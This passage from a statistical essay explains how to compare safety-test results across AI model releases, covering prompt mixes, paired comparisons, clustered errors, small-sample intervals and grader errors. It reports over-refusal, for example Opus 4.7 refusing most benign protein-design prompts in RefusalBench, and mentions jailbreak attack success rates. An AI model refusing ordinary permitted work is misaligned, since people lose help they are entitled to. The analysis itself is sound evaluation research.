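| Straight line | 121 | 2 |
| Curve (quadratic) | 83 | 1 |
| One step, between Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 | 79 | 2 |
| No trend, but a separate level for Sonnet 5 | 15 | 2 |

Fitting a curve or a step explains little of the scatter. Giving Sonnet 5 its own level explains most of it with no more parameters than a line, and the separate level could be justified because Sonnet is a different product class. But the data include only one Sonnet model, so a difference between classes can't be separated from a quirk of that release. The comparison was also made after the outlier was known.

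In the API results, which are without the claude.ai instructions, Sonnet 5 has the second-highest rate of the four, which is evidence against Sonnet models simply being safer. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were both tested with and without the instructions, with thinking on and off in each condition. The rate is 2.55 points lower with the instructions for Sonnet 5, but only 1.33 points lower for Opus 4.8. Much of the scatter on claude.ai therefore seems to come from how each model responds to its instructions, which a trend in the models themselves would not capture.

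An analyst could separate these explanations with a longer series of releases. Röver and Friede describe models in which each group has its own level and all groups share one τ, so the estimate of scatter for even a small group draws on data from the others. For AI releases, the groups would be product classes, with a common slope for release date. Nakao and Takemoto's mixed model had this structure, with model families as the groups. But every added level or curve uses a degree of freedom, and Röver and Friede relay warnings about overfitting and data dredging when there are few studies. With four releases and three product classes, a model with separate levels and a common slope would fit the data perfectly, leaving no residual scatter from which to estimate τ.

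## Running every release on the same prompts

The weights in the previous sections depend on how precisely testers measured each rate, not on what the rate measures. When a developer enlarges a test, it usually adds something new, such as another kind of harm, another language or a harder style of request. The new rate is then more precise, but it measures something different from the earlier ones. Supporters of fixed tests conclude that the test design matters more than the fitting method, and that every release on a trend line should answer the same prompts.

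### Better in every category, worse overall

Suppose a test contains plain harmful requests and disguised ones, in which the user hides the aim behind a story. The developer tests one release, then adds 8,000 disguised requests before testing the next.

| Kind of request | Older release: responses | Older release: harmful | Newer release: responses | Newer release: harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
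| Plain | 9,000 | 1.0% | 9,000 | 0.8% |
| Disguised | 1,000 | 10.0% | 9,000 | 8.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 1.9% | 18,000 | 4.4% |

The newer release does better on both kinds of request, but its overall rate is more than twice as high because disguised requests now make up half the test instead of a tenth. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The rise of 2.5 points has a half-width of 0.4, so sampling error can't explain it. Weighting the releases can't remove it either, because a line fitted to two points passes through both whatever their weights.

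Standardisation can. The analyst chooses one mix of categories and applies it to every release. If m is a category's share of the chosen mix, p the release's rate in that category and n the number of responses behind it, then

standardised rate = Σmp, with variance Σm²p(1 − p)/n

With the old mix of 90% plain and 10% disguised requests, the rate falls from 1.90% to 1.52%. With an even mix, it falls from 5.5% to 4.4%. Both are improvements of 20%, but the drop in percentage points is nearly three times as large with the even mix (1.10 ± 0.98, compared with 0.38 ± 0.32). The even mix has the wider interval because it gives half the weight to disguised requests, and the older release has only 1,000 of them. An analyst who has the counts for each category can make a similar correction with a binomial regression that gives each category its own intercept, so that the slope measures change within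 categories.

Standardisation requires a rate for every category in every release, so it can't include categories that an older test lacked. It also assumes that the prompts within each category stayed equally hard. If one category improves while another gets worse, the chosen category mix can determine whether the overall rate rises or falls.

### How Anthropic's tests have changed

Between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, Anthropic extended its single-turn test to more policy areas and replaced a small subset of the prompts. On the updated test, in English only, the harmful-output rate was 2.73% for Opus 4 and 1.24% for Opus 4.1. The Claude 4 system card, published three months earlier, had reported 1.57% for Opus 4. Comparing the rates from each model's own card therefore gives an improvement of 0.33 percentage points, while comparing both models on the updated test gives 1.49.

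The next change was the move from English to six languages. Anthropic published separate results for each language in the Opus 4.5 card, so readers can see the effect of the language mix alone.

| Release | Harmful-output rate, English | Harmful-output rate, six languages | Change, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | 0.86% | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.69% | 1.13% | +0.44 |
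| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.62% | 0.69% | +0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.41% | 0.22% | −0.19 |

Sonnet 4.5 does better than the older Opus 4.1 in English but worse across six languages, because its rate is higher in all five of the added languages. The slope of an equal-weight line through all four releases changes less with the choice of languages, at −0.26 points per release in English and −0.24 across all six. Mixing English and six-language rates is riskier. The rate falls by 1.02 points from Opus 4.1's English result to Opus 4.5's six-language result, but by 0.64 points when both releases are measured across six languages.

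Those changes are easy to spot in the cards, but a later one is not. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards describe the test in the same terms, and their half-widths imply samples of roughly the same size, but the two cards report different results for Opus 4.8.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Own card | Opus 5 card | Change, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful-output rate, API | 2.02% ± 0.11 | 2.54% ± 0.13 | +0.52 |
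| Harmful-output rate, claude.ai | 0.83% ± 0.07 | 1.21% ± 0.09 | +0.38 |
| Over-refusal rate, API | 0.36% ± 0.04 | 0.35% ± 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Over-refusal rate, claude.ai | 0.49% ± 0.05 | 0.55% ± 0.06 | +0.06 |

Both changes in the harmful-output rate are too large to be sampling error. Anthropic attributes them to routine updates, the same reason it gave in September for its larger restatement of Fable 5's rate. New instructions on claude.ai could explain part of the change in the second row, but none of the change in the first, because the API tests use no such instructions.

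The four running releases scatter around their trend line with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.39 points, which is about the same size as the change in Opus 4.8's claude.ai rate. If a reader took that rate from the model's own card and the other three from the July table, the precision-weighted slope would change from −0.075 ± 0.047 to +0.078 ± 0.041. Both slopes appear significant, but they have opposite signs even though the models are the same.

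OpenAI's documents also have breaks of this kind. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra introduces a new suite of alignment evaluations and compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. Such comparisons help show the change between two releases, but a reader can't link it to the previous change unless an earlier model took the same tests.

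### Comparing two releases prompt by prompt

Shared prompts also make a comparison more precise. Part of the error in any measured rate comes from which prompts happened to be in the test. If the test contains unusually tricky prompts, both releases will tend to look worse than they should, and this shared error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. With sampling variances v₁ and v₂ and a correlation r between the two errors,

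variance of the difference = v₁ + v₂ − 2r√(v₁v₂)

Suppose two releases each answer the same 10,000 prompts once.

| | Newer release harmless | Newer release harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older release harmless | 9,860 | 20 |
| Older release harmful | 50 | 70 |

The harmful-output rate falls from 1.2% to 0.9%. An analyst who had only these two rates would have to treat the errors as independent, and would report a change of −0.30 ± 0.28 points. The paired calculation uses the prompts on which the releases differ. Write b for the 50 prompts where only the older release gave a harmful response, c for the 20 where only the newer one did, and N for the number of prompts:

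variance of the difference = [b + c − (b − c)²/N]/N²

This gives −0.30 ± 0.16. The correlation is 0.67, so an unpaired comparison would need about three times as many prompts to be as precise.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the rate hasn't changed, a prompt on which the releases differ is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 30/√70 = 3.6

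The unpaired z is only 2.1. McNemar's test excludes the 9,930 prompts on which the releases agree, because they provide no evidence about which release is safer.

Pairing helps because releases tend to fail on the same difficult prompts. If every prompt were equally likely to draw a harmful response, the correlation would be zero and pairing would not help. Negative correlations widen the interval. They are unlikely between successive versions of one model but can occur between models from different developers. In *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), the prompts that DeepSeek R1 refused tended to be ones that Claude models answered, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.33.

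### From pairs to a trend

With three or more releases, the analyst needs a variance for each rate and a covariance for each pair of rates. Generalised least squares puts them all in a matrix V and chooses the line that minimises

e′V⁻¹e

where e is the list of residuals, e′ is the same list written as a row, and V⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. If all the covariances are zero, this becomes the precision-weighted fit. If the rates all have the same variance v and every pair has the same correlation r, the line is the equal-weight line, and the variance of its slope is

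v(1 − r)/Σ(x − x̄)²

The factor 1 − r appears because an error common to all releases moves the fitted line up or down without changing its slope. A correlation of 0.67 between every pair of releases narrows the slope's interval by 43%. But neighbouring releases are probably more alike than distant ones, and the slope depends mainly on the first and last releases. If the correlation is 0.67 between neighbours, 0.45 at two steps and 0.30 at three, the interval for four releases narrows by only about 12%.

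Anthropic doesn't publish results for individual prompts, so an outside reader can't calculate the correlations for the running data. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, generalised least squares would give a slope of −0.078 ± 0.033 points per release, compared with −0.075 ± 0.047 from precision weights. These intervals cover only sampling error. Adding between-release variance to the diagonal of V widens the interval back to about ±0.75. With samples this large, shared prompts are useful mainly because they keep the test's content constant. The gain in precision matters more in small tests.

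### Three Opus releases on 141 prompts

RefusalBench is a small test of this kind. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the task stays the same while the target protein becomes riskier, from an ordinary human protein (benign) to one from a dangerous pathogen (borderline) to one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls (dual-use). In May 2026, they sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, including three successive Opus releases, and three AI judges classified the responses.

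| Prompts | Refused by Opus 4.5 | Refused by Opus 4.6 | Refused by Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Weidener and colleagues tested for any difference among the three releases with Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two releases. This Q is not the Q that measures scatter around a line. Its value was 212 over 703 matched trials, whereas we would expect about 2 if nothing had changed.

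The paired comparisons show that the change happened between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, when 112 trials changed from answer to refusal and one changed back. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three trials changed to refusal and three changed back. An unpaired analysis of the trials from 4.5 and 4.6 would give a change of 0 ± 4.5 points, while pairing gives 0 ± 0.7. Pairing can therefore provide good evidence that two releases hardly differ, when an unpaired analysis would only fail to find a difference.

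Those intervals treat the five trials of a prompt as independent, but they are not. Weidener and colleagues therefore also took the majority result for each prompt. No prompt changed between the first two releases, and the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 2% for the share of similar prompts that would change. Between the last two releases, 23 prompts changed to refusal and none changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split this one-sided would be about 1 in 4 million. Of the 23 prompts, 21 were benign.

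A straight line through the overall rates rises by 8 points per release, but the actual rates were flat in the first step and jumped by 16 points in the second. The size of that jump also depends on the equal mix of the three tiers. The over-refusal rate would have risen by 43 points on a test with only benign prompts, while a test with only dual-use prompts would have shown no change.

Even when testers use the same prompts for every release, their results may reflect filters around the model as well as the model itself. The judges gave the same reason code to 99.8% of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models. Weidener and colleagues think a filter applying a few standard refusals could explain this, so they attribute the results to the whole service, including any filters around the model. Outside testers can't hold those filters constant between releases.

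### Eight multimodal releases and twelve open ones

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested two generations of four model families on the same 726 adversarial prompts. Half the prompts were text only and half included an image. Each generation produced 2,904 responses. People rated the responses for harm on a five-point scale, giving 82,256 ratings in all. The statistical model includes a difficulty level for each prompt and a severity level for each annotator, which extends the paired comparison to all eight models.

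Ford and colleagues also report attack success rates, the share of prompts that drew any harmful content. The overall changes they state don't match the rates they print. The figures here are averages of those printed rates across the two prompt types.

| Family | First generation | Second generation | Change in printed rates | Change stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 5.5% | 27% | +21 points | +8% |
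| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | under 3% | about 20% | at least +16 points | +10% |
| Pixtral 12B to Large | 68% | 55% | −13 points | −7% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Omni | 34% | 34% | about 0 | −5% |

Both versions show GPT and Claude becoming more vulnerable and Pixtral becoming less vulnerable. The size of each change is uncertain, and so is the direction for Qwen.

The raters are another weak point, since 17 people rated the first generation and 12 the second. Unless some people rated both, separating stricter raters from more harmful responses requires assuming that the two groups were equally strict on average. But stricter raters would tend to raise the scores of all four families, so a difference in strictness is unlikely to explain why scores rose for GPT and Claude but fell for Pixtral.

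*The Moving Target*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers three generations each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It tests each generation on five trust-related benchmarks with three prompt wordings, for a total of 180 evaluations with 200 decisions each, or 36,000 decisions. The average absolute change between neighbouring generations was well above what chance would produce if the results were independent. If the generations answered the same items and tended to fail on the same ones, chance would produce smaller differences than it would with independent results, and the evidence of real change would be stronger.

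An absolute change counts rises and falls alike, so this result doesn't show whether the models became more trustworthy. It does support the audit's narrower conclusion that a score for one generation should not be assumed to hold for the next without a new measurement.

### Retired models, saturated tests and new graders

Critics of fixed tests point out that outside testers can't give a model new prompts once a company withdraws it from its API. Developers can keep their old models, but the comparison tables in their system cards list few models. Only one model, Opus 4.8, appears in both Anthropic's table for Opus 4.8 and its table for Opus 5.

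Fixed tests also stop being informative as models approach 0% or 100%. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 card that both of its single-turn tests were close to this point. It later introduced harder versions but retired them by Opus 4.8 because recent models scored at or near the maximum. The company now prefers to have policy experts refresh the standard prompts as threats and usage change, which keeps the test relevant but makes releases harder to compare. Opus models have already reached the ceiling on RefusalBench's 47 dual-use prompts, so those prompts can't show any further increase in refusals.

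A fixed test may also leak into training, so a better result may reflect familiarity with the prompts. Weidener and colleagues published their 141 main prompts, which makes this possible for future models. They withheld the text of 15 others that any well-aligned model should refuse, and published only digital fingerprints that researchers can use to verify a copy. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarified which alignment evaluations the company had built after training. Those tests can't have leaked into that model's training, but there are no earlier results to compare until someone runs older releases on them.

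Choosing prompts because an older model failed on them can also favour newer models. OpenAI checks that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Suppose each of those attacks works on the old model 20% of the time, and testers added it to the collection after an attempt that worked. The old model's recorded failure rate on the collection is then 100%, but an identical model would fail only 20% of the time. For a fair comparison, testers have to run the old model again instead of using the results that led them to choose the prompts.

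Changes of grader are easier to correct for, because testers can store the old responses and regrade them even after a model is no longer available. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6 as its grader for the Opus 4.8 card, and warned that the new grader catches moderate violations the old one may have passed as harmless. In a side test for RefusalBench, the original judges were unavailable, and one replacement applied the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the responses it judged, compared with 17% and 10% for the other two judges. Weidener and colleagues inspected the affected responses and found long technical answers, so they stopped counting that label as a refusal in the side test.

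### Linking an old test to a new one

A developer can update a test without losing the trend by running at least one release on both versions. The difference between that release's two rates shows how much the new test changes its rate, and the analyst can adjust the earlier releases' rates by the same amount. If no release is run on both versions, a change in the rate could come from the model or from the test, and the rates alone cannot show which.

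Opus 4.8 can be such a link on the API, where all three Opus models have results with thinking both on and off. Opus 4.7's harmful-output rate was 2.57% on the earlier test, and Opus 5's was 3.66% on the later one.

| Treatment of Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Slope, points per release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave as published | 2.57% | 2.54% | 3.66% | +0.55 |
| Add 0.52 points | 3.09% | 2.54% | 3.66% | +0.29 |
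| Multiply by 2.54/2.02 | 3.23% | 2.54% | 3.66% | +0.21 |

The link removes at least about half of the apparent deterioration. The exact share depends on whether the new test adds a fixed number of points to every rate or raises every rate in proportion, and a single linking release isn't enough to tell which. Linking also adds sampling error. With the additive link, the half-width of the slope's interval grows from 0.10 to 0.13 if all the errors are independent.

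A larger uncertainty is whether the new test affects every model equally. Anthropic's move from English to six languages affected models differently. It lowered Opus 4.1's rate by 0.38 percentage points, so an analyst who used that model as the only link between the two tests would have predicted a six-language rate of 0.31% for Sonnet 4.5, when the actual rate was 1.13%. Across the four models with results on both tests, the shift had a standard deviation of about 0.36 points, nearly as large as the scatter between releases in the running data.

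Using more linking releases reduces this error, but if shifts varied that much, the average from four links would still have a standard error of about 0.18 points. Developers can also keep a block of old prompts in every new version of the test and publish its results separately, as a smaller but unbroken series. RefusalBench's rules for new versions provide for "bridge snapshots" whenever a major change breaks the series.

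## How much information a sample really holds

The variances used so far come from p(1 − p)/n, or from published half-widths that seem to be based on it. That formula holds only if the n responses are independent and correctly graded. Safety tests often fail both conditions, because testers translate and repeat prompts and have another model grade the responses. A release can then get too much weight even if its responses were counted correctly.

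### Translations and repeated trials

Suppose testers write 1,000 harmful requests and give each one to a model in seven languages, collecting 7,000 responses. A model that refuses a request in English will probably refuse it in French too, so the French response adds less information than a response to a new request would.

Write m for the number of responses per prompt. Score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The variance of one prompt's total score then consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

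mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p)

Adding this up over all the prompts and dividing by n² gives

variance of the rate = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would give an equally precise estimate. The beta-binomial model of scatter between releases has the same formula, with responses grouped by release instead of by prompt.

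| Correlation ρ | Effective size of 7,000 responses (1,000 prompts, seven languages) | Effective size of 705 responses (141 prompts, five trials) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7,000 | 705 |
| 0.1 | 4,375 | 504 |
| 0.3 | 2,500 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 1,750 | 235 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 141 |

The rate alone doesn't determine ρ, the correlation between repeated trials of the same prompt. A model with a 1% harmful-output rate might have a 1% chance of failing on each trial of any prompt, in which case repeated trials are independent and ρ is 0. Or it might always fail on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest, in which case ρ is 1 and repeating a prompt adds no information.

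Correcting for this can change which of two releases gets more weight. Suppose release A answers 1,000 prompts in all seven languages, and release B answers 4,000 different prompts of the same kind, each in only one of those languages. Both have a measured rate of 2%, and ρ is 0.3.

| | Release A | Release B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Half-width if all responses were independent | 0.33 points | 0.43 points |
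| Design effect | 2.8 | 1 |
| Effective sample size | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Corrected half-width | 0.55 points | 0.43 points |

A has 1.75 times the weight of B before the correction, but B has 1.6 times the weight of A after it. The correction reverses the order whenever ρ is above 0.125.

### Clustered standard errors

An analyst with the individual scores doesn't need to estimate ρ separately. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought to AI evaluation a method that social scientists had developed for grouped data. It adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error:

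clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ(s − s̄)(s′ − s̄)

Here s and s′ are the scores of two different responses in the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If responses in a group tend to be harmful together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, but if the responses are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

If 1,000 prompts are each run in seven languages and 70 of the 7,000 responses are harmful, the ordinary confidence interval has a half-width of 0.23 percentage points. The clustered half-width is also 0.23 if the harmful responses came from 70 different prompts, but it is 0.62 if they came from ten prompts that failed in all seven languages.

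Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM consists of school math problems translated into several languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the two standard errors, and the last column is calculated from it.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Effective sample size |
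| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has by far the most questions but holds less information than RACE-H. Ignoring the grouping would make the DROP interval less than a third of its proper width.

MGSM is the closest parallel to a translated safety test. With ten versions of each problem, its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. If each prompt went to the Claude models in seven languages, Fable 5 and Opus 5 gave seven responses per prompt, while Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave 14 because testers ran them with thinking both on and off. With the same ρ, the design effects would be 2.68 for the first pair and 4.64 for the second.

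| Release | Recovered n | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 57,000 | about 12,300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 29,000 | about 10,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 62,000 | about 13,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 28,000 | about 10,400 |

The largest sample is then only 1.3 times as large as the smallest, instead of 2.2 times. Widening the published half-widths to match changes the precision-weighted slope from −0.075 ± 0.047 to −0.038 ± 0.092 points per release. The apparent improvement is then no longer significant, even if sampling error is the only noise.

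This calculation is speculative, because harmful responses may be more or less correlated than answers to mathematics problems, and running a prompt with thinking on and off may not be like asking a question in two translations. The calculation would also count the correlation twice if Anthropic had already allowed for it. That seems unlikely, because the recovered n roughly doubles when a second thinking setting is added, as it would if Anthropic had treated the two settings as independent.

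Repeated trials of one prompt are a group too. Miller recommends averaging the trials for each question and computing the standard error from those averages, and warns against pooling the trials as if they were separate questions. He calculates that when the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, four times by half and six times by five ninths. In this case, no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

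### These prompts, or prompts like them

Whether the choice of questions should count as a source of error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, starts from this point and distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that might have been included. The same distinction applies to harmful-output and over-refusal rates.

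For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is that a model may answer the same question differently next time, and enough repeats remove it. Generalized accuracy has the further uncertainty that another set of questions might have been easier or harder. With N prompts and K trials of each, the two variances are

benchmark: W/(NK)

generalized: (B + W/K)/N

where W is the average variance between trials of one prompt, and B is the variance between prompts in their true rates. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, W is 1/6 and B is 1/12. For 141 prompts and a rate of 50%, the half-widths are as follows.

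| Trials per prompt | Half-width for these 141 prompts | Half-width for all similar prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| 5 | 3.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.8 points |

An analyst who treated the 705 responses from five trials as independent would get a margin of error of 3.7 points, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the publication, uses results from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, to show that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

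A trend claim usually needs the generalized version, because "newer releases are safer" is a claim about the requests users will make, not the ones in the test. The generalized version is the only option if each release was tested on different prompts, since one release's prompts may have been harder. If all releases answered the same prompts, the benchmark variance is enough to show that the newer ones do better on those prompts. A broader claim needs an interval that allows for the choice of prompts, although comparing releases prompt by prompt cancels much of the error from that choice.

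The generalized interval treats the prompts as a random draw from what Miller calls a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, but policy experts write safety prompts deliberately, and nobody can list the population those prompts represent. The interval accounts for chance in which prompts the experts happened to write, but not for the possibility that real users ask for different things.

To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models. In its simplest form, such a model is a logistic regression with an extra term for each question:

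log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model + easiness of the question

The easiness terms share a distribution whose spread the analyst estimates, as the release deviations did in the random-effects trend. Keller and colleagues tested the approach in simulations and on 22 language models across three benchmarks. According to NIST, well-specified mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions about the data, some of which the analyst can check.

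The statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. NIST found that results on the table task were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions than results on the logic task. The ρ in the design effect is therefore higher for the table task, so a tester with money for more responses would learn more from new table questions than from repeats.

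Adding release number to such a model lets it estimate a trend while accounting for repeated prompts. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) comes close to this, using a mixed model to compare successive Gemini versions while accounting for differences between test items. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also gives each prompt its own starting level, because it ran its prompts several times under different conditions.

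### Intervals for a single rate

Even when responses are independent, the usual confidence interval is unreliable in small samples, because it relies on a normal approximation that the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies only in large ones. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this interval and others on simulated benchmarks. They drew true success rates evenly from 0% to 100%, generated data sets of 3 to 100 questions from each, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

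That average understates the problem for safety tests, where rates are often close to zero. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones. When that happens, the interval has zero width and misses the true rate, so its coverage is only about 63%.

The Wilson interval, published in 1927, avoids this by keeping every candidate rate p that is compatible with the measured rate p̂:

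|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error comes from the candidate rate rather than the measured one, so it doesn't vanish when p̂ is zero. Squaring both sides and solving the quadratic gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 1 harmful response in 100, z² is 3.84 and the formula becomes

(0.0100 + 0.0192 ± 0.0274)/1.0384

For 1 in 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.18% to 5.4%, whereas the normal approximation runs from below zero to 2.95%. For 0 in 100, the Wilson interval is 0% to 3.7%.

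A Bayesian interval is almost as easy to calculate. If we assume beforehand that every true rate is equally likely, then after seeing y harmful responses in n, the rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + y and 1 + n − y. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. For 1 harmful response in 100, that is 0.24% to 5.4%. Bowyer and colleagues found that both this interval and Wilson's had close to the right coverage even in small samples, and they recommend either.

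Arawjo (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* while building evalstats, a software package for small evaluations. His simulations used samples of up to 100 and 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, several of them near 0% or 100%. The bootstrap interval in the table covers the middle 95% of the rates calculated from the re-drawn samples.

| 95% interval | Average coverage | Worst case | Average coverage on real evaluation data |
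| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 91.0% |

The bootstrap fails for the same reason as the normal approximation. If a sample contains no harmful responses, neither does any re-draw from it, so the interval has zero width however many re-draws are taken. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100.

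None of this matters much for the four running releases, because each has at least 400 harmful responses. For Opus 5, the Wilson formula moves the centre of the interval by less than 0.01 points.

Wilson's formula also assumes independent responses, so it needs the effective sample size in place of n when testers repeat or translate prompts. Clustered standard errors don't fully solve the problem in small tests, because they still rely on the normal approximation. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, the intervals from Miller's method contained the true rate too rarely when there were few questions. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own rate had the right coverage at every sample size.

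### Grading errors that more responses can't reduce

Suppose an automatic grader wrongly marks a share f of harmless responses as harmful (false positives) and misses a share g of the harmful ones (false negatives). If the true rate is p, the measured rate q will average

q = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

With p = 1%, f = 0.5% and g = 20%, the measured rate is 0.80% + 0.495%, or about 1.3%. The grader is right about 99.3% of responses, but it inflates the rate by nearly a third. When harm is rare, even a small false-positive rate matters because it applies to almost every response. Sample size doesn't appear in the formula, so a million responses would only measure 1.3% more exactly. Solving for p gives the correction:

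p = (q − f)/(1 − f − g)

If the grading error rates f and g are the same for every release, grading errors can't reverse a trend. They only flatten it somewhat, multiplying the slope by 1 − f − g, which is 0.795 in this example. A change of grader is more serious. If four releases all have a true rate of 1% and the developer switches to a stricter grader halfway through, the measured rates can show a trend that doesn't exist.

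| Releases | f | g | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1, old grader | 0.2% | 30% | 0.90% |
| 2 and 3, new grader | 0.5% | 10% | 1.40% |

With 28,000 responses per release, an equal-weight fit gives a slope of +0.20 points per release, with a half-width of 0.06 from sampling error. The fit appears to show a clear deterioration, even though the models haven't changed. More responses would make this false trend look more certain, but the correction returns all four rates to 1%.

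The same grader can also make different errors on different releases. Arawjo shows this with synthetic data on two versions of an AI tool for practising job interviews, one of which gives users shorter feedback. The shorter version is truly better by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but the grader gives higher scores to longer feedback, so its scores show no difference (−0.08, 95% interval −1.15 to 0.98). The grader's agreement with human labels was high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a routine check of agreement would not have revealed the problem. In safety tests, a grader may instead give worse scores to longer responses. Anthropic notes that in multi-turn testing Opus 5 tends to give longer and more detailed responses than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. If a grader misclassified responses as harmful because they were detailed, f would be higher for Opus 5 than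 for its predecessors. There is no evidence that Anthropic's grader makes this error.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require separate estimates of f and g. People label a random subset of the responses, and the analyst adds the average difference between human and grader scores in that subset to the grader's overall average. A refinement gives the grader less weight when its scores agree poorly with human scores. In the interview-practice example, 15 human labels per version were enough to recover an advantage of 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32).

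The corrected rate is only as precise as those labels allow. If people label L of the n responses and r is the correlation between their scores and the grader's, the effective number of human labels is

L/(1 − r²(1 − L/n))

For the grader that is right 99.3% of the time, r² is about 0.49. If a developer has 28,000 graded responses and people label 500 of them, the corrected rate is about as precise as a rate estimated from 960 human-labelled responses. Its interval has a half-width of roughly 0.6 points, compared with 0.13 for the uncorrected rate.

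Even that is optimistic, because 500 random responses at a 1% rate would contain only about five harmful ones. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels per condition, but a random 30 would include no harmful responses about three quarters of the time. For rare harms, people can instead check every response the grader flagged, about 360 of the 28,000 in this example. That removes the false positives, and they can then check a random sample of the unflagged responses to estimate how many harmful ones the grader missed. They have to repeat both checks for each release, since the grader's errors may differ between releases.

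## When weighting changes the verdict on improvement

Corrections for repeated prompts or small samples change the weights but don't always change the trend. Precision weighting makes the flat trend in harmful outputs across the four Claude releases on claude.ai look like an improvement. It makes almost no difference in three other series for the same releases, all from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and a short identity explains why the effect varies.

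### What separates the two slopes

Start from the equal-weight line, and write each measured rate as its fitted value plus a residual e:

y = a + bx + e

Multiply this equation by the coefficients c of the precision-weighted fit, which sum to zero and whose products with the release numbers sum to 1. Adding up over the releases then removes a and leaves b unchanged:

Σcy = aΣc + bΣcx + Σce = b + Σce

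The last term, Σce, is the slope of a precision-weighted line fitted to the residuals. In words,

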